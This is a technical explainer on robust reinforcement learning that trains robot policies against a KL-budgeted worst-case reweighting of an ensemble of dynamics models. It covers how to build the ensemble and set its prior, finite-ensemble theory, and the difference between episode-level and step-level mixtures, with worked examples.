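# Robust reinforcement learning against a KL-limited worst-case mixture of dynamics models

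## Background: policies, dynamics models and worst-case training

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train controllers that keep working when the world behaves differently from their training environment. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training on real hardware is slow and sometimes breaks the hardware, so engineers usually train in a simulator, but every simulator has some errors in its physics. One way to deal with these errors is to train on several simulators at once and give extra weight, up to a fixed limit, to the ones in which the controller currently does badly.

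### The Markov decision process

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For a two-legged walking robot, the *state* s is the list of joint angles and velocities at one instant, along with the height and speed of the torso. The *action* a is the set of torques the motors apply over the next fraction of a second. The *transition kernel* p, more commonly called the *dynamics model*, gives the probability distribution of the next state for each state and action. For the robot, it consists of the laws of mechanics with particular values for mass, friction and motor strength. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number for each step, such as forward speed minus a penalty for energy use. The *discount* γ, a number just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. "Markov" refers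 to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A *policy* π is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the discounted sum of that stream is the *return*. Its expected value is

J(π, p) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the average runs over starting states, the policy's own random choices and whatever randomness p contains. J has two arguments. The same policy has one expected return under a light robot and another under a heavy one. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, keep rewards between 0 and 1 in their definitions, so at γ = 0.99 no policy could return more than 100.

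The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, for a given policy and a given dynamics model. A robot with many continuous joint variables has too many states to tabulate, so training fits a neural network, the *critic*, to approximate V. The policy is usually a second neural network. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change to that network's parameters raises expected return fastest. Algorithms estimate it from recorded runs, raising the probability of actions that led to more reward than the critic predicted and lowering the probability of those that led to less. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm that Kim and Sreenath build on, also restrains how much a single update changes the policy. Ordinary PPO optimizes the policy only for the dynamics that generated the recorded runs.

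### Why a policy trained on one model fails on another

If the real robot carries a battery that makes its torso 30% heavier than the simulated one, a push that used to swing the body over the standing leg falls a little short, and the free foot lands early. The robot is then in a posture it rarely reached in training, so the policy and critic have had little data to learn from there, and the next action is worse than the last. These small errors compound until the robot falls. Training only for return in one simulator can make the problem worse, because that objective doesn't reward a safety margin that slows the robot in that simulator.

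Kim and Sreenath measured the effect on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, one at a time, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the nominal value, with 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. Policies from plain PPO did well inside that range and collapsed outside it. The researchers designed the experiment to show the advantages of their own method over PPO, but the finding agrees with much older work on small problems without neural networks. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that optimal solutions to MDPs are very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often have to estimate from limited data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, criticizes the practice at the time of treating such estimates as exact.

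Uncertainty about which model is right is called *epistemic*. For example, the robot's mass is a fixed number that the engineer does not know but could find by weighing it. Randomness within a model is called *aleatoric*. Gusts of wind are an example, because even someone who knew the statistics of the wind perfectly could not predict the next gust. The expectation in J averages over the gusts but takes the mass as given.

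Averaging over both the uncertainty about the dynamics model and the randomness within each model can hide how much a policy depends on which model is correct. Suppose there are ten equally plausible models. One policy falls in a tenth of its runs under every model, because of gusts. Another never falls under nine of the models and always falls under the tenth. Both have the same average rate of falls, but a particular robot has one fixed mass, so with the second policy it will either always fall or never fall. Shifting weight toward the tenth model reveals this difference, because it raises the second policy's average rate of falls and leaves the first's unchanged.

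Iyengar follows a convention from decision analysis in which "uncertainty" means randomness with known probabilities and "ambiguity" means that the probabilities are unknown. The term *ambiguity set*, for the collection of dynamics that might be true, comes from this convention, though many other authors call the same object an uncertainty set. Kim and Sreenath use an ensemble of deterministic simulators with different physical parameters, so the spread between its members is epistemic. They leave aleatoric uncertainty out of scope.

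### KL divergence and the objective

Let p₁ to p_K be K dynamics models, and let the *prior* ρ be a list of K weights that add up to 1 and express how plausible each model looked beforehand. A minimisation step, called the *adversary*, then replaces ρ with the weights w that make the policy's average return as low as possible. Some limit on w is necessary, because without one the adversary would always put all the weight on the worst model, however implausible.

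The limit is on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of weights:

D(w‖ρ) = Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ / ρₖ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two models with prior (0.5, 0.5) and adversarial weights (0.7, 0.3),

D = 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.1532 ≈ 0.082 nats.

The divergence is zero when w equals ρ and positive otherwise. Moving all the weight onto one of the two models would give a divergence of log 2, about 0.693 nats. The adversary cannot give any weight to a model with zero prior weight, since that would make the divergence infinite.

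If we drew models at random using w, each draw would on average favour w over ρ by D nats of log-likelihood. With D = 0.082, ten draws would give an average log-likelihood ratio of 0.82, which corresponds to odds of only about 2.3 to 1. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) are therefore a mild distortion of an even prior, and a handful of observations could hardly rule them out.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping them in the example gives 0.087 instead of 0.082, and the difference can be far larger for lopsided weights. Nilim and El Ghaoui discuss ambiguity sets that use each order. The sets they derive from the likelihood of observed data put the observed frequencies first and the unknown distribution second, while their relative entropy models put the unknown distribution first and a fixed reference second. The KL limit on ensemble weights uses the same order as the relative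 entropy models, with the adversary's weights first and the prior second.

With a *KL budget* κ, the largest divergence allowed, the training objective fits on one line:

maximise over π the minimum, over all w with D(w‖ρ) ≤ κ, of Σₖ wₖ J(π, pₖ).

The inner minimum is the policy's *robust value*. To illustrate the objective with made-up returns, suppose the robot is either light or heavy, with prior probability 0.5 each, and compare a policy that takes long strides with one that takes short strides. A budget of 0.0823 nats lets the adversary shift the weights as far as 0.3 on the light model and 0.7 on the heavy one.

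| Policy | Return if light | Return if heavy | Average under the prior | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 100 | 40 | 70 | 58 |
| Short strides | 72 | 64 | 68 | 66.4 |

Long strides score slightly higher under the prior, but short strides score more than eight points higher under the worst weights within the budget. With κ = 0, the adversary cannot change the weights, so the objective is the average return under the prior. Training on that average is *domain randomization*, in which each run draws the simulator's parameters from a fixed distribution. With κ at log 2 or above, the adversary can put all the weight on the heavy robot, and the robust value is the lower of the two returns. Budgets between these extremes respond to a common complaint in the field, repeated by Kim and Sreenath, that a policy optimised for one nominal model is fragile, while one optimised against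 every conceivable model is too conservative to be useful.

### Where the idea came from

Iyengar traces planning against unknown transition probabilities to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who confined the transition matrix to a polytope (a region with flat sides). He notes that this line of work increased the computation needed to solve the problem at least tenfold and did not settle how to choose the polytope. The modern *robust Markov decision process* (MDP) dates from the early 2000s, and later papers cite two journal articles for it, Iyengar (2005) and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005). In a robust MDP, each state and action has a set of possible next-state distributions, and a policy's value is its expected reward under the worst choice from those sets. Iyengar identified *rectangularity* as the assumption that makes the problem tractable. It means that an adversary's choice of distribution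 at one state and action does not restrict its later choices. Ordinary dynamic programming can then find the worst case by working backwards in time, solving one small problem for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that when KL divergence bounds the sets, each small problem reduces to a search over a single number, so robustness adds almost no computation.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also drew a distinction relevant to ensembles, between an adversary that chooses the transition probabilities once and one that can change them at every step. The first is closer to a robot with a fixed but unknown mass, but over a finite horizon the resulting game seemed hard to solve, so they solved the step-by-step version and used it as a pessimistic bound. The step-by-step adversary can produce physically impossible robots, such as one that is heavy whenever it lifts its left leg and light whenever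 it lifts its right. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes the more general point that sets built separately for each state and action may contain transitions that would never occur where the policy is used, which makes the policies too conservative. Many papers still use such sets. For example, *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) draws a KL ball around each next-state distribution and each reward distribution, and proves a bound on the data needed to learn a robust policy. The bound does not diverge as the balls shrink.

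Economists have used a similar structure. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who has one approximating model and doubts it. The decision maker considers a set of other models that would be hard to distinguish from it with finite data, using relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) to measure the size of the set. A malevolent second agent picks the worst model in the set, which gives a bound on how badly a decision rule could perform. One version of the problem sets a hard limit on relative entropy, another penalizes each unit of it, and a Lagrange multiplier connects the two.

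*Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) then applied the penalty version to weights on a short list of models. Its consumer considers two models of consumption growth in the United States, one in which growth in one quarter is a poor predictor of growth in the next, and one in which growth has a highly persistent component. Data from 1948 to 2009 are not enough to tell which is right, so the consumer shifts probability towards whichever model implies lower future utility. The ensemble adversary is mostly the same construction, with return in place of utility and K simulators in place of the two models. However, Hansen and Sargent penalize KL divergence from the starting probabilities, whereas the later work limits it, and they also update those starting probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in.

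In robotics, training on ensembles of dynamics models came before the KL limit on their weights. In 2016, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced EPOpt, which trains on the worst-scoring part of a simulator ensemble. The usual reference for domain randomization is a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues. Kim and Sreenath object that randomization treats every perturbation alike, although some are much harder than others. In their Walker2d runs, returns dropped near the edges of the training range even though training had covered those edges.

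Recent work combines these two lines of research. Liu and Xu assume that the true dynamics are a weighted mixture of known base models and confine the weights to a ball around a nominal set of weights. They analyse three divergences, including KL. Kim and Sreenath's deep reinforcement learning algorithm, RAPO, puts a KL budget on the weights of K physics simulators and also has a second adversary that acts on individual transitions.

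## Building the ensemble and setting the prior

Liu and Xu's theory assumes the base models are known. In practice someone has to choose them, and the choice matters a great deal because the adversary can only move weight between the models in the ensemble. Engineers can get models from physics simulators, neural networks fitted to data, a Bayesian posterior, or experts who disagree.

### Physics simulators with different constants

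Kim and Sreenath copy one simulator K times, scale its physical constants differently in each copy, and compute each copy's next state from the same state and action. The predicted next states differ only because the constants do, so their spread reflects only epistemic uncertainty.

Every member of such an ensemble obeys the simulator's mechanics, even in states the real robot has never visited. An engineer can interpret each member ("the torso is 30% heavier") and build the whole ensemble before collecting any data. But the copies share the same equations. If the simulator treats a flexible cable as a rigid rod, all K copies do too, and varying the masses doesn't represent that mistake.

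The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two values for each of the four parameters in the Walker2d tests would make 16 models, and five values would make 625, so an ensemble of 16 or 32 has to leave out most combinations.

### Neural networks fitted to data

Where no good simulator exists, the models can be learned from recorded transitions. The usual example is PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018. *DR-PETS* (Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues, 2025) describes PETS as several neural networks trained on a log of states, actions and next states. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of these distributions. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), each network in this type of ensemble trains on its own *bootstrapped*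 version of the log, sampled with replacement so that some transitions appear more than once and others not at all.

The width of each Gaussian represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the hope that the networks converge to the same predictions where there is data and disagree elsewhere. Networks can also learn unmodelled effects, such as the flexing of the cable, if the log contains them.

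However, the ensemble's disagreement comes only from random starting weights and resampling, and several recent studies find that it is too small. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published five-network model of a four-legged robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error at a hundred steps, but the true values fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, against 68% for a calibrated Gaussian.

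Singh attributes part of the gap to the ensemble's design. The five networks share most of their layers, and at each step the code feeds all of them their mean prediction, so their differences never build up. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. An episode-level mixture does this automatically because one model generates the whole run. Singh used one robot, one gait and 200 seconds of data, and trained no policy, so the effect on a controller's performance is unknown.

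Ensembles can also underestimate uncertainty outside reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks trained to imitate crash simulations. Nine had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, the tenth had 6.69%, and the ensemble's uncertainty bands were severely overconfident. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) uses the term "epistemic collapse" for networks that have different weights but compute nearly the same function.

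Narrow spread is a bigger problem for a reweighting adversary than for methods that subtract a penalty wherever the networks disagree. Singh notes that a larger penalty weight can compensate for a constant error in the spread. A larger KL budget cannot do the same for reweighting, because the average return under any weights lies between the lowest and highest returns in the ensemble. If five networks all predict returns between 80 and 82, the robust value cannot fall below 80 at any KL budget, even if the true return is 40.

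Disagreement can also stop predicting error as the policy changes. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when the actions came from the task policy, and 0.027 when they were random. Robust training changes the policy, which can then move into regions where higher disagreement no longer indicates higher error.

The networks can also be badly wrong in those regions, and a policy trained on them can learn to exploit the errors. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by ending a simulated run once any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Without that rule, the policy meant to be more robust did worse than the one it started from. The rule only catches errors on which the networks disagree, so it doesn't help with the shared errors that Singh measured.

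### Posterior samples and rival experts

A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over dynamics models given the data. If it can be sampled, an engineer can draw K models and give each a weight of 1/K, since more plausible models are drawn more often. The exact posterior is intractable for complicated systems. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an ensemble of networks as a scalable approximation to it, which brings back the problem of networks that are too alike.

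A Gaussian process is a distribution over smooth functions, with a posterior mean and variance that can be computed in closed form. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues, 2023) fits one to a simulator by repeatedly querying the state and action with the largest posterior standard deviation. It then keeps only the posterior mean and puts a KL ball around it. Drawing K functions from the posterior would instead give an ensemble that preserves the epistemic uncertainty. The paper's model also has a separate Gaussian noise term for aleatoric uncertainty.

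Rival expert models represent uncertainty about the equations themselves. Hansen and Sargent's two models of consumption growth are an example, and a robotics version might pair a rigid-cable simulator with a flexible-cable one. This is the most direct way to represent a structural mistake that someone already suspects. But experts rarely supply more than a few models, and there is no sampling procedure to determine how much weight each should get.

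### Setting the prior

The simplest prior gives each of the K models a weight of 1/K. PETS weights its networks this way, Lin and colleagues start from these weights, and Kim and Sreenath use them in the version of their method without reweighting. The resulting prior still depends on where the models lie in the space of possible dynamics, so equal weights don't make it neutral.

Suppose the robot's mass could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value, and two engineers each build a large ensemble with a uniform prior. The first spaces the models evenly in mass, so half of them are heavier than nominal. The second spaces them evenly in acceleration per unit of force, which is 1/mass and runs from 0.67 to 2 times nominal, so only a quarter are heavier. To raise the total weight on the heavier models to 70%, the adversary needs a KL divergence from the prior of about 0.08 nats in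 the first ensemble and 0.45 in the second. The same KL limit therefore gives very different protection.

Near-duplicate models distort a uniform prior. If nine of ten networks make almost the same predictions, the prior in effect puts 90% on one model. If the tenth is badly trained, it still gets 10%, and the adversary will shift weight towards it whenever its errors lower the return.

If logged data from the real system is available, the prior can be set with Bayes' rule. Each model's weight is its initial plausibility times the probability it assigns to the recorded transitions, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. A deterministic simulator needs a noise model first, because otherwise it assigns probability zero to almost any real log.

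The resulting weights can become extreme. At 50 measurements a second, 20 seconds of data is 1,000 transitions. If one of two models fits better by an average of just 0.01 nats per transition, the odds in its favour reach about 22,000 to 1. Moving half the weight back to the other model would then require a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats. Such odds make sense if one model is exactly right and the prediction errors are independent, but robust training is used because these conditions usually don't hold. Raising the likelihood to a power below 1, or keeping a minimum weight on every model, lets the adversary shift more weight within its KL limit.

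Lin and colleagues reweight their models by multiplying the uniform prior by exp(−cF), where c is a positive constant and F is the average squared gap between the critic's value estimate and the one implied by the model's predicted next state. This shifts weight towards models that agree with the critic. The KL-limited adversary's weights have the same exponential form, but are larger for models under which the policy does badly. Because F does not compare predictions with recorded next states, a model can gain weight by agreeing with a critic that is wrong. The likelihood of real transitions is a safer choice for a prior meant to express plausibility.

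A third option is to fit a distribution over simulator parameters to the log and draw the ensemble from it. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, do this by maximum likelihood. They prove that the estimate converges in probability to the true dynamics as data accumulate, under mild regularity conditions and *identifiability*, meaning that different parameters produce distinguishable data. Identifiability can fail even for a frictionless arm moving in a horizontal plane. Doubling both its inertia and its motor strength leaves the motion unchanged, so both settings fit the log equally well. The two settings would predict different motion if the arm carried an added payload, and the fitted distribution might not include the correct one.

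A distribution fitted to past data also concentrates on the system as it was when the data were logged. If batteries age or loads change, the prior should be wider than the fitted distribution. Kim and Sreenath leave building ensembles and priors from real-world data to future work.

### What reweighting cannot cover

A model outside the ensemble has a prior weight of zero, so the adversary can't use it under any finite KL budget. Mixing models doesn't fill the gaps between them. An even mixture of robots at 0.8 and 1.2 times the nominal mass produces a light robot or a heavy one with equal probability, never one of nominal mass. A policy trained on the two may still work at 1.0 if its return varies smoothly with mass, but the objective doesn't guarantee it. Good performance is even less assured at 1.5, which is outside the ensemble's range.

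Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that the worst case may lie between sampled models, but argue that their second adversary, which acts on individual transitions, guarantees robustness beyond the finite set. Their algorithm doesn't support that guarantee, because this adversary only reweights next states drawn from the ensemble, favouring states with lower critic values. With K deterministic simulators, there are at most K distinct next states for each state and action. The adversary can mix them differently at every step, but it can't reach a next state that none of the simulators produces. The gains they measured outside the training range are therefore useful evidence that the policy generalises, but they don't guarantee robustness.

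Other ambiguity sets include a wider range of dynamics. In the model that Ramesh and colleagues use, Gaussian noise gives every next state some probability density, so an adversary with a KL limit can shift the whole prediction. Shifting its mean by two standard deviations takes a KL divergence of 2 nats. Jesawada and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, so their set includes dynamics that are close to those of a network in the ensemble but not in the ensemble themselves. To make the problem solvable, they assume the set is small enough for a first-order approximation of the return.

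### How many models are enough

When the models are drawn at random from a prior, they can miss a rare but harmful region by chance. If the region has 5% of the prior mass, the probability that K independent draws include it at least once is 1 − 0.95^K. This probability is 56% for 16 draws and reaches 95% at 59 draws. An engineer who already knows about the region can put a model there and give it a prior weight of 5%, so random draws matter for the regions nobody has thought of.

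Kim and Sreenath tested four ensemble sizes on four simulated robots, with five random seeds each. The table shows the chance of including a 5% region, with their mean normalised returns listed below it.

| | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of including a 5% region | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| Hopper | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Walker2d | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
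| HalfCheetah | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ant | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Increasing the ensemble from 4 models to 16 improved scores on every robot, most of all on Ant. Going from 16 to 32 changed no score by more than 0.02, and the standard deviations across seeds were between 0.02 and 0.05, so the test doesn't show whether 32 models are better than 16. It also doesn't show that 16 models are enough for safety, because the scores are average returns, and a policy that fails badly in a small region can still have a good average.

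### The finite-ensemble theory

Kim and Sreenath also prove that a large enough ensemble approximates the full prior. Let h be a model's score, an estimate of how well the current policy does under it. The adversary's weights are proportional to the prior times exp(−βh), where the tilt β sets how strongly they lean towards low scores. Define

Z(β) = E[exp(−βh)], averaged over the prior, and

Φ(β) = −(1/β) log Z(β) − κ/β.

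The maximum of Φ over β is the lowest average score the adversary can reach within its budget κ. A finite ensemble replaces Z with Z_K, the average of exp(−βh) over K models.

The proof assumes that the models are independent draws from the prior and that the scores lie in a range of width H. It also assumes that the tilt lies between two positive limits, β_min and β_max, and that the variance of the scores under the tilted weights is at least some σ² > 0 for every tilt in that range. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, then keeps Z_K within order K^(-1/2) of Z for all tilts at once. The error bound for the maximum of Φ shrinks at the same rate, so four times as many models halve it. The theorem does not cover a hand-built grid, because its models are not independent draws. Drawing more models also brings the ensemble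 closer to the prior but does not correct errors in the prior.

Taking logarithms introduces a constant factor of up to exp(β_max H) into the bound, or about 22,000 when β_max H = 10. Kim and Sreenath call their test of ensemble size consistent with the K^(-1/2) rate, but four sizes are weak evidence. If the shortfall in return followed that rate exactly, the Ant scores at K = 4 and K = 16 would imply about 0.65 at K = 32, where Kim and Sreenath measured 0.61. The same calculation for Walker2d gives 0.75, which matches the measured score.

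One step of the theory has a gap. Kim and Sreenath state that the optimal tilt for the finite ensemble, β_K, also approaches the optimal tilt for the full prior, β*, at rate K^(-1/2). Write ε for the largest difference between Φ and its finite-ensemble version, and μ for the minimum curvature they assign to Φ. Their proof arrives at

(μ/2)(β_K − β*)² ≤ 2ε, and so |β_K − β*| ≤ √(4ε/μ).

Since ε is of order K^(-1/2), its square root is of order K^(-1/4), so under that bound, halving the error in the tilt takes sixteen times as many models instead of four. The curvature bound also holds only where the tilted weights stay within the KL budget, and β_K can lie beyond that range.

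The stated rate can also be derived another way. At the optimal tilt β, the KL divergence of the tilted weights from the prior equals κ. The derivative of this divergence with respect to β is β times the variance of the scores, and the assumptions keep that derivative above β_min σ². The finite-ensemble divergence is computed from averages of bounded quantities, so it differs from the full divergence by order K^(-1/2). If the finite-ensemble and full optimal tilts both lie inside the allowed range, they therefore differ by at most this gap divided by β_min σ².

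The K^(-1/2) result for the robust value doesn't depend on the faulty step, because it compares only the maximum values of the two functions, not where they occur. But the result is for an adversary that picks a new tilt at every state and action, while RAPO's training loop computes one set of model weights per update and applies it everywhere.

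## Writing the min-max objective

RAPO's theory and its training loop differ in how often the adversary may choose new weights. That choice belongs to the objective, and it can change a policy's robust value several times over. Written in full, the objective is

max over π ∈ Π of min over w ∈ W of Σₖ wₖ J(π, pₖ),

with W = { w : wₖ ≥ 0, Σₖ wₖ = 1, D(w‖ρ) ≤ κ }.

Π is the set of policies available to training. It could contain only policies that depend on the current state, or also policies that depend on the whole run so far, and the difference matters below. W is the set of weights that the KL budget allows. J(π, pₖ) is the expected return when model k generates every transition in the run. The minimum sits inside the maximum, so the adversary picks w knowing the policy. The policy's average return is therefore guaranteed to be at least the robust value for any weights in W.

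Since each J uses a single model from start to finish, the sum describes an *episode-level mixture*, which draws model k with probability wₖ at the start of a run and keeps it to the end. Kim and Sreenath define their robust objective this way. Later in the same paper, where they analyse policy improvement, they switch to the averaged dynamics model

p̄(s′|s, a) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(s′|s, a).

Running a policy under p̄ is equivalent to drawing a new model at every step, which is a *step-level mixture*. In a third version, the adversary can choose different weights at each state and action.

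### The same weights, different values

Suppose a robot survives every step under model A and fails on its first step under model B. The weights are equal, a run lasts at most ten steps, and each step survived earns 1. Under the episode-level mixture, the expected return is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The step-level mixture draws a new model at every step, so the robot has a 1/2 chance of surviving each step it reaches, and its expected return is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1024, or about 1.

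With a budget of 0.0823 nats, the adversary can lower the weight on A to 0.3. The episode-level value then falls to 3 and the step-level value to 0.43. For a weight w on model A, the episode-level value is 10w and the step-level value is w + w² + … + w¹⁰, so only the episode-level value is linear in the weights. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) find the same nonlinearity in *Robust Successor Features*, where the dynamics are weighted sums of fixed components. If they learn values under one set of weights and then substitute another, the answer is exact only for the first transition, because the later ones still follow the old weights.

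When the models are similar, the two mixtures give nearly the same value over short runs. If A and B give survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 per step, ten steps are worth 8.98 in the episode-level mixture and 8.96 in the step-level one. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) describes solving the averaged model as the simplest approximation to the episode-level problem. This approximation gets worse over long runs. With the same two models and 1,000 steps, the values are about 66 and 49.

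The step-level value can also be far too high. For example, a cart starts in the middle of a table and falls off if it gets 6 cm from its starting point. It drifts 1 cm left per step under one model and 1 cm right under the other, and the policy does nothing to correct the drift. The cart therefore falls at the sixth step under either model. In the step-level mixture with equal weights, the drifts mostly cancel, and the cart is still on the table after ten steps in 87% of runs. Even an adversary that chooses new weights at every position, with a KL limit of 0.0823 nats each time, can only raise the probability of drifting outwards to 0.7. The cart then stays on the table in 48% of runs, compared with none under either model alone.

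This matters for Kim and Sreenath's claim that fixing the dynamics for each episode, as their tests do, is weaker than letting the dynamics vary adversarially at every step. The claim is true if the step-by-step adversary's set contains every individual model, since the adversary could then reproduce any of them by choosing it at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui's pessimistic bound relies on both adversaries choosing from the same set. With a KL limit on the weights, the set contains every model only if κ is at least log(1/ρₖ) for each k, which is log 16, or 2.77 nats, for 16 equally weighted models. Below that, as with the cart, the step-by-step value can be the more optimistic one.

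The same κ also allows a step-by-step adversary more total distortion than an episode-level one, because the limit applies at each step rather than once per run. Over ten steps, the divergence between the step-by-step adversary's sequence of models and the prior's can reach 10κ.

### What a fixed but unknown model costs

The episode-level mixture is the natural description of a robot with a fixed but unknown mass, but it violates dynamic programming's requirement that the future depend only on the current state and action. The future also depends on which model is generating the run, and the run so far is evidence about which one it is. In the ten-step example, surviving the first step proves that model A is true, so the other nine steps are worth 9. A calculation with the averaged model still gives model B a probability of one half at that point, so it values those steps at about 1.

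Policies with memory can use this evidence. Suppose a robot has to climb two stairs. One gait works if the robot is light and another if it is heavy, and the wrong gait ends the run. Reaching the top gives a reward of 1. The robot's state after the first stair doesn't depend on which gait it used. The prior gives the two models equal weight, and the KL budget again allows weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

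| Policy | Success if light | Success if heavy | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light gait on both stairs | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A separate coin toss for each stair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss for the first stair, then the same gait again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last policy needs memory because its choice of gait on the second stair depends on which gait worked on the first. Without memory, no policy can do better than 0.3.

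In *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) study the episode-level problem with fixed weights, which corresponds to κ = 0. They apply it to preventive treatment for high blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models disagree about a patient's cardiovascular risk, and look for one treatment policy that does well on a weighted average of the models. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time, but Steimle and colleagues show that this problem is at least NP-hard even without an adversary, so no known polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance.

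*Infinite-Horizon MMDPs* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) reports NP-hardness results for both finite and infinite horizons. According to *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle et al., 2021), exact methods had relied on mixed-integer programs. In these programs, binary variables encode the policy and continuous variables encode its value under each model.

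At the other extreme, κ is so large that the adversary can put all the weight on the worst model. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) cover this case for finite horizons in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. For policies with memory, they cite earlier proofs that the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of storage, and it contains NP. For randomized policies that see only the current state and time, they prove that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. On the staircase, for example, if a memoryless policy uses the light gait with probabilities q₁ and q₂ on the two stairs, its success rates are the polynomials q₁q₂ for a light robot and (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) for a heavy one.

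Hiding the model does not make every planning problem harder. Bovy and colleagues show that planning for an agent that never observes anything stays NP-complete when the model is hidden. A hidden mixture of such problems is a problem of the same kind, with the model as one more thing the agent can't see. A hidden mixture of ordinary MDPs, however, isn't an MDP, because the state no longer contains everything that matters for the future.

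Su and Petrik's algorithm, CADP, finds good memoryless policies without solving the problem exactly. It keeps a separate value function for each model and tracks bₜ,ₖ(s), the joint probability that model k is true and that the policy is in state s at time t. The calculation starts from b₁,ₖ(s) = ρₖ μ(s), where μ is the distribution of starting states, and moves forward with

bₜ₊₁,ₖ(s′) = Σₛ,ₐ pₖ(s′|s, a) πₜ(a|s) bₜ,ₖ(s).

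CADP then works backwards in time, picking the action in each state with the highest average value across models, weighted by b. An earlier algorithm by Steimle's group, Weight-Select-Update, uses the initial weights ρ everywhere, so it ignores the information that reaching a state gives about which model is correct. Su and Petrik prove that CADP never does worse than Weight-Select-Update and that each iteration improves the policy or leaves it unchanged, until the policy reaches a local maximum. They acknowledge that policies with memory could in principle do better, but in their experiments existing algorithms for finding such policies gave worse results than CADP.

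CADP handles finite tables of states with fixed weights, so it does not solve the min-max problem and would need changes to work on a walking robot. The hardness results are less of an obstacle for deep reinforcement learning because they concern finding the exact optimum, which training a neural network does not guarantee even with one model. For fixed weights, the gradient of the episode-level objective is the weighted average of K ordinary policy gradients, and drawing one model per episode is enough to estimate it. The practical difficulty is that a critic given only the state must assign it a single value, even though the state may be worth 9 under one model and 0 under another.

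### Choosing weights at each state and action

Rectangularity removes the problem of evidence. If the adversary can choose new weights at every step, earlier transitions say nothing about later ones. Liu and Xu build their *linear mixture robust MDP* on this assumption. At each state and action, their ambiguity set contains the next-state distributions

Σₖ wₖ pₖ(·|s, a), for all w with D(w‖ρ) ≤ κ,

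and the full set is the product of these sets over all states, actions and time steps. Their notation clashes with the notation here in several places.

| Quantity | Symbol here | Liu and Xu's symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weights | w | θ |
| Prior | ρ | θ⁰ |
| KL budget | κ | ρ |
| Number of models | K | d |
| Model k's next-state distribution | pₖ | φₖ |
| Tilt | β | 1/λ |
| Recorded runs | N | K |

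The robust value of a policy then satisfies a Bellman equation. With h for the time step,

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + min over w of Σₖ wₖ E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)], with s′ drawn from pₖ(·|s, a),

and Vₕ(s) is the average of Qₕ(s, a) over the policy's actions. Inside the minimum there are only K numbers, the expected next-state value under each model, so the adversary solves a small problem at each state and action. The optimal policy can be deterministic, and it needs no memory.

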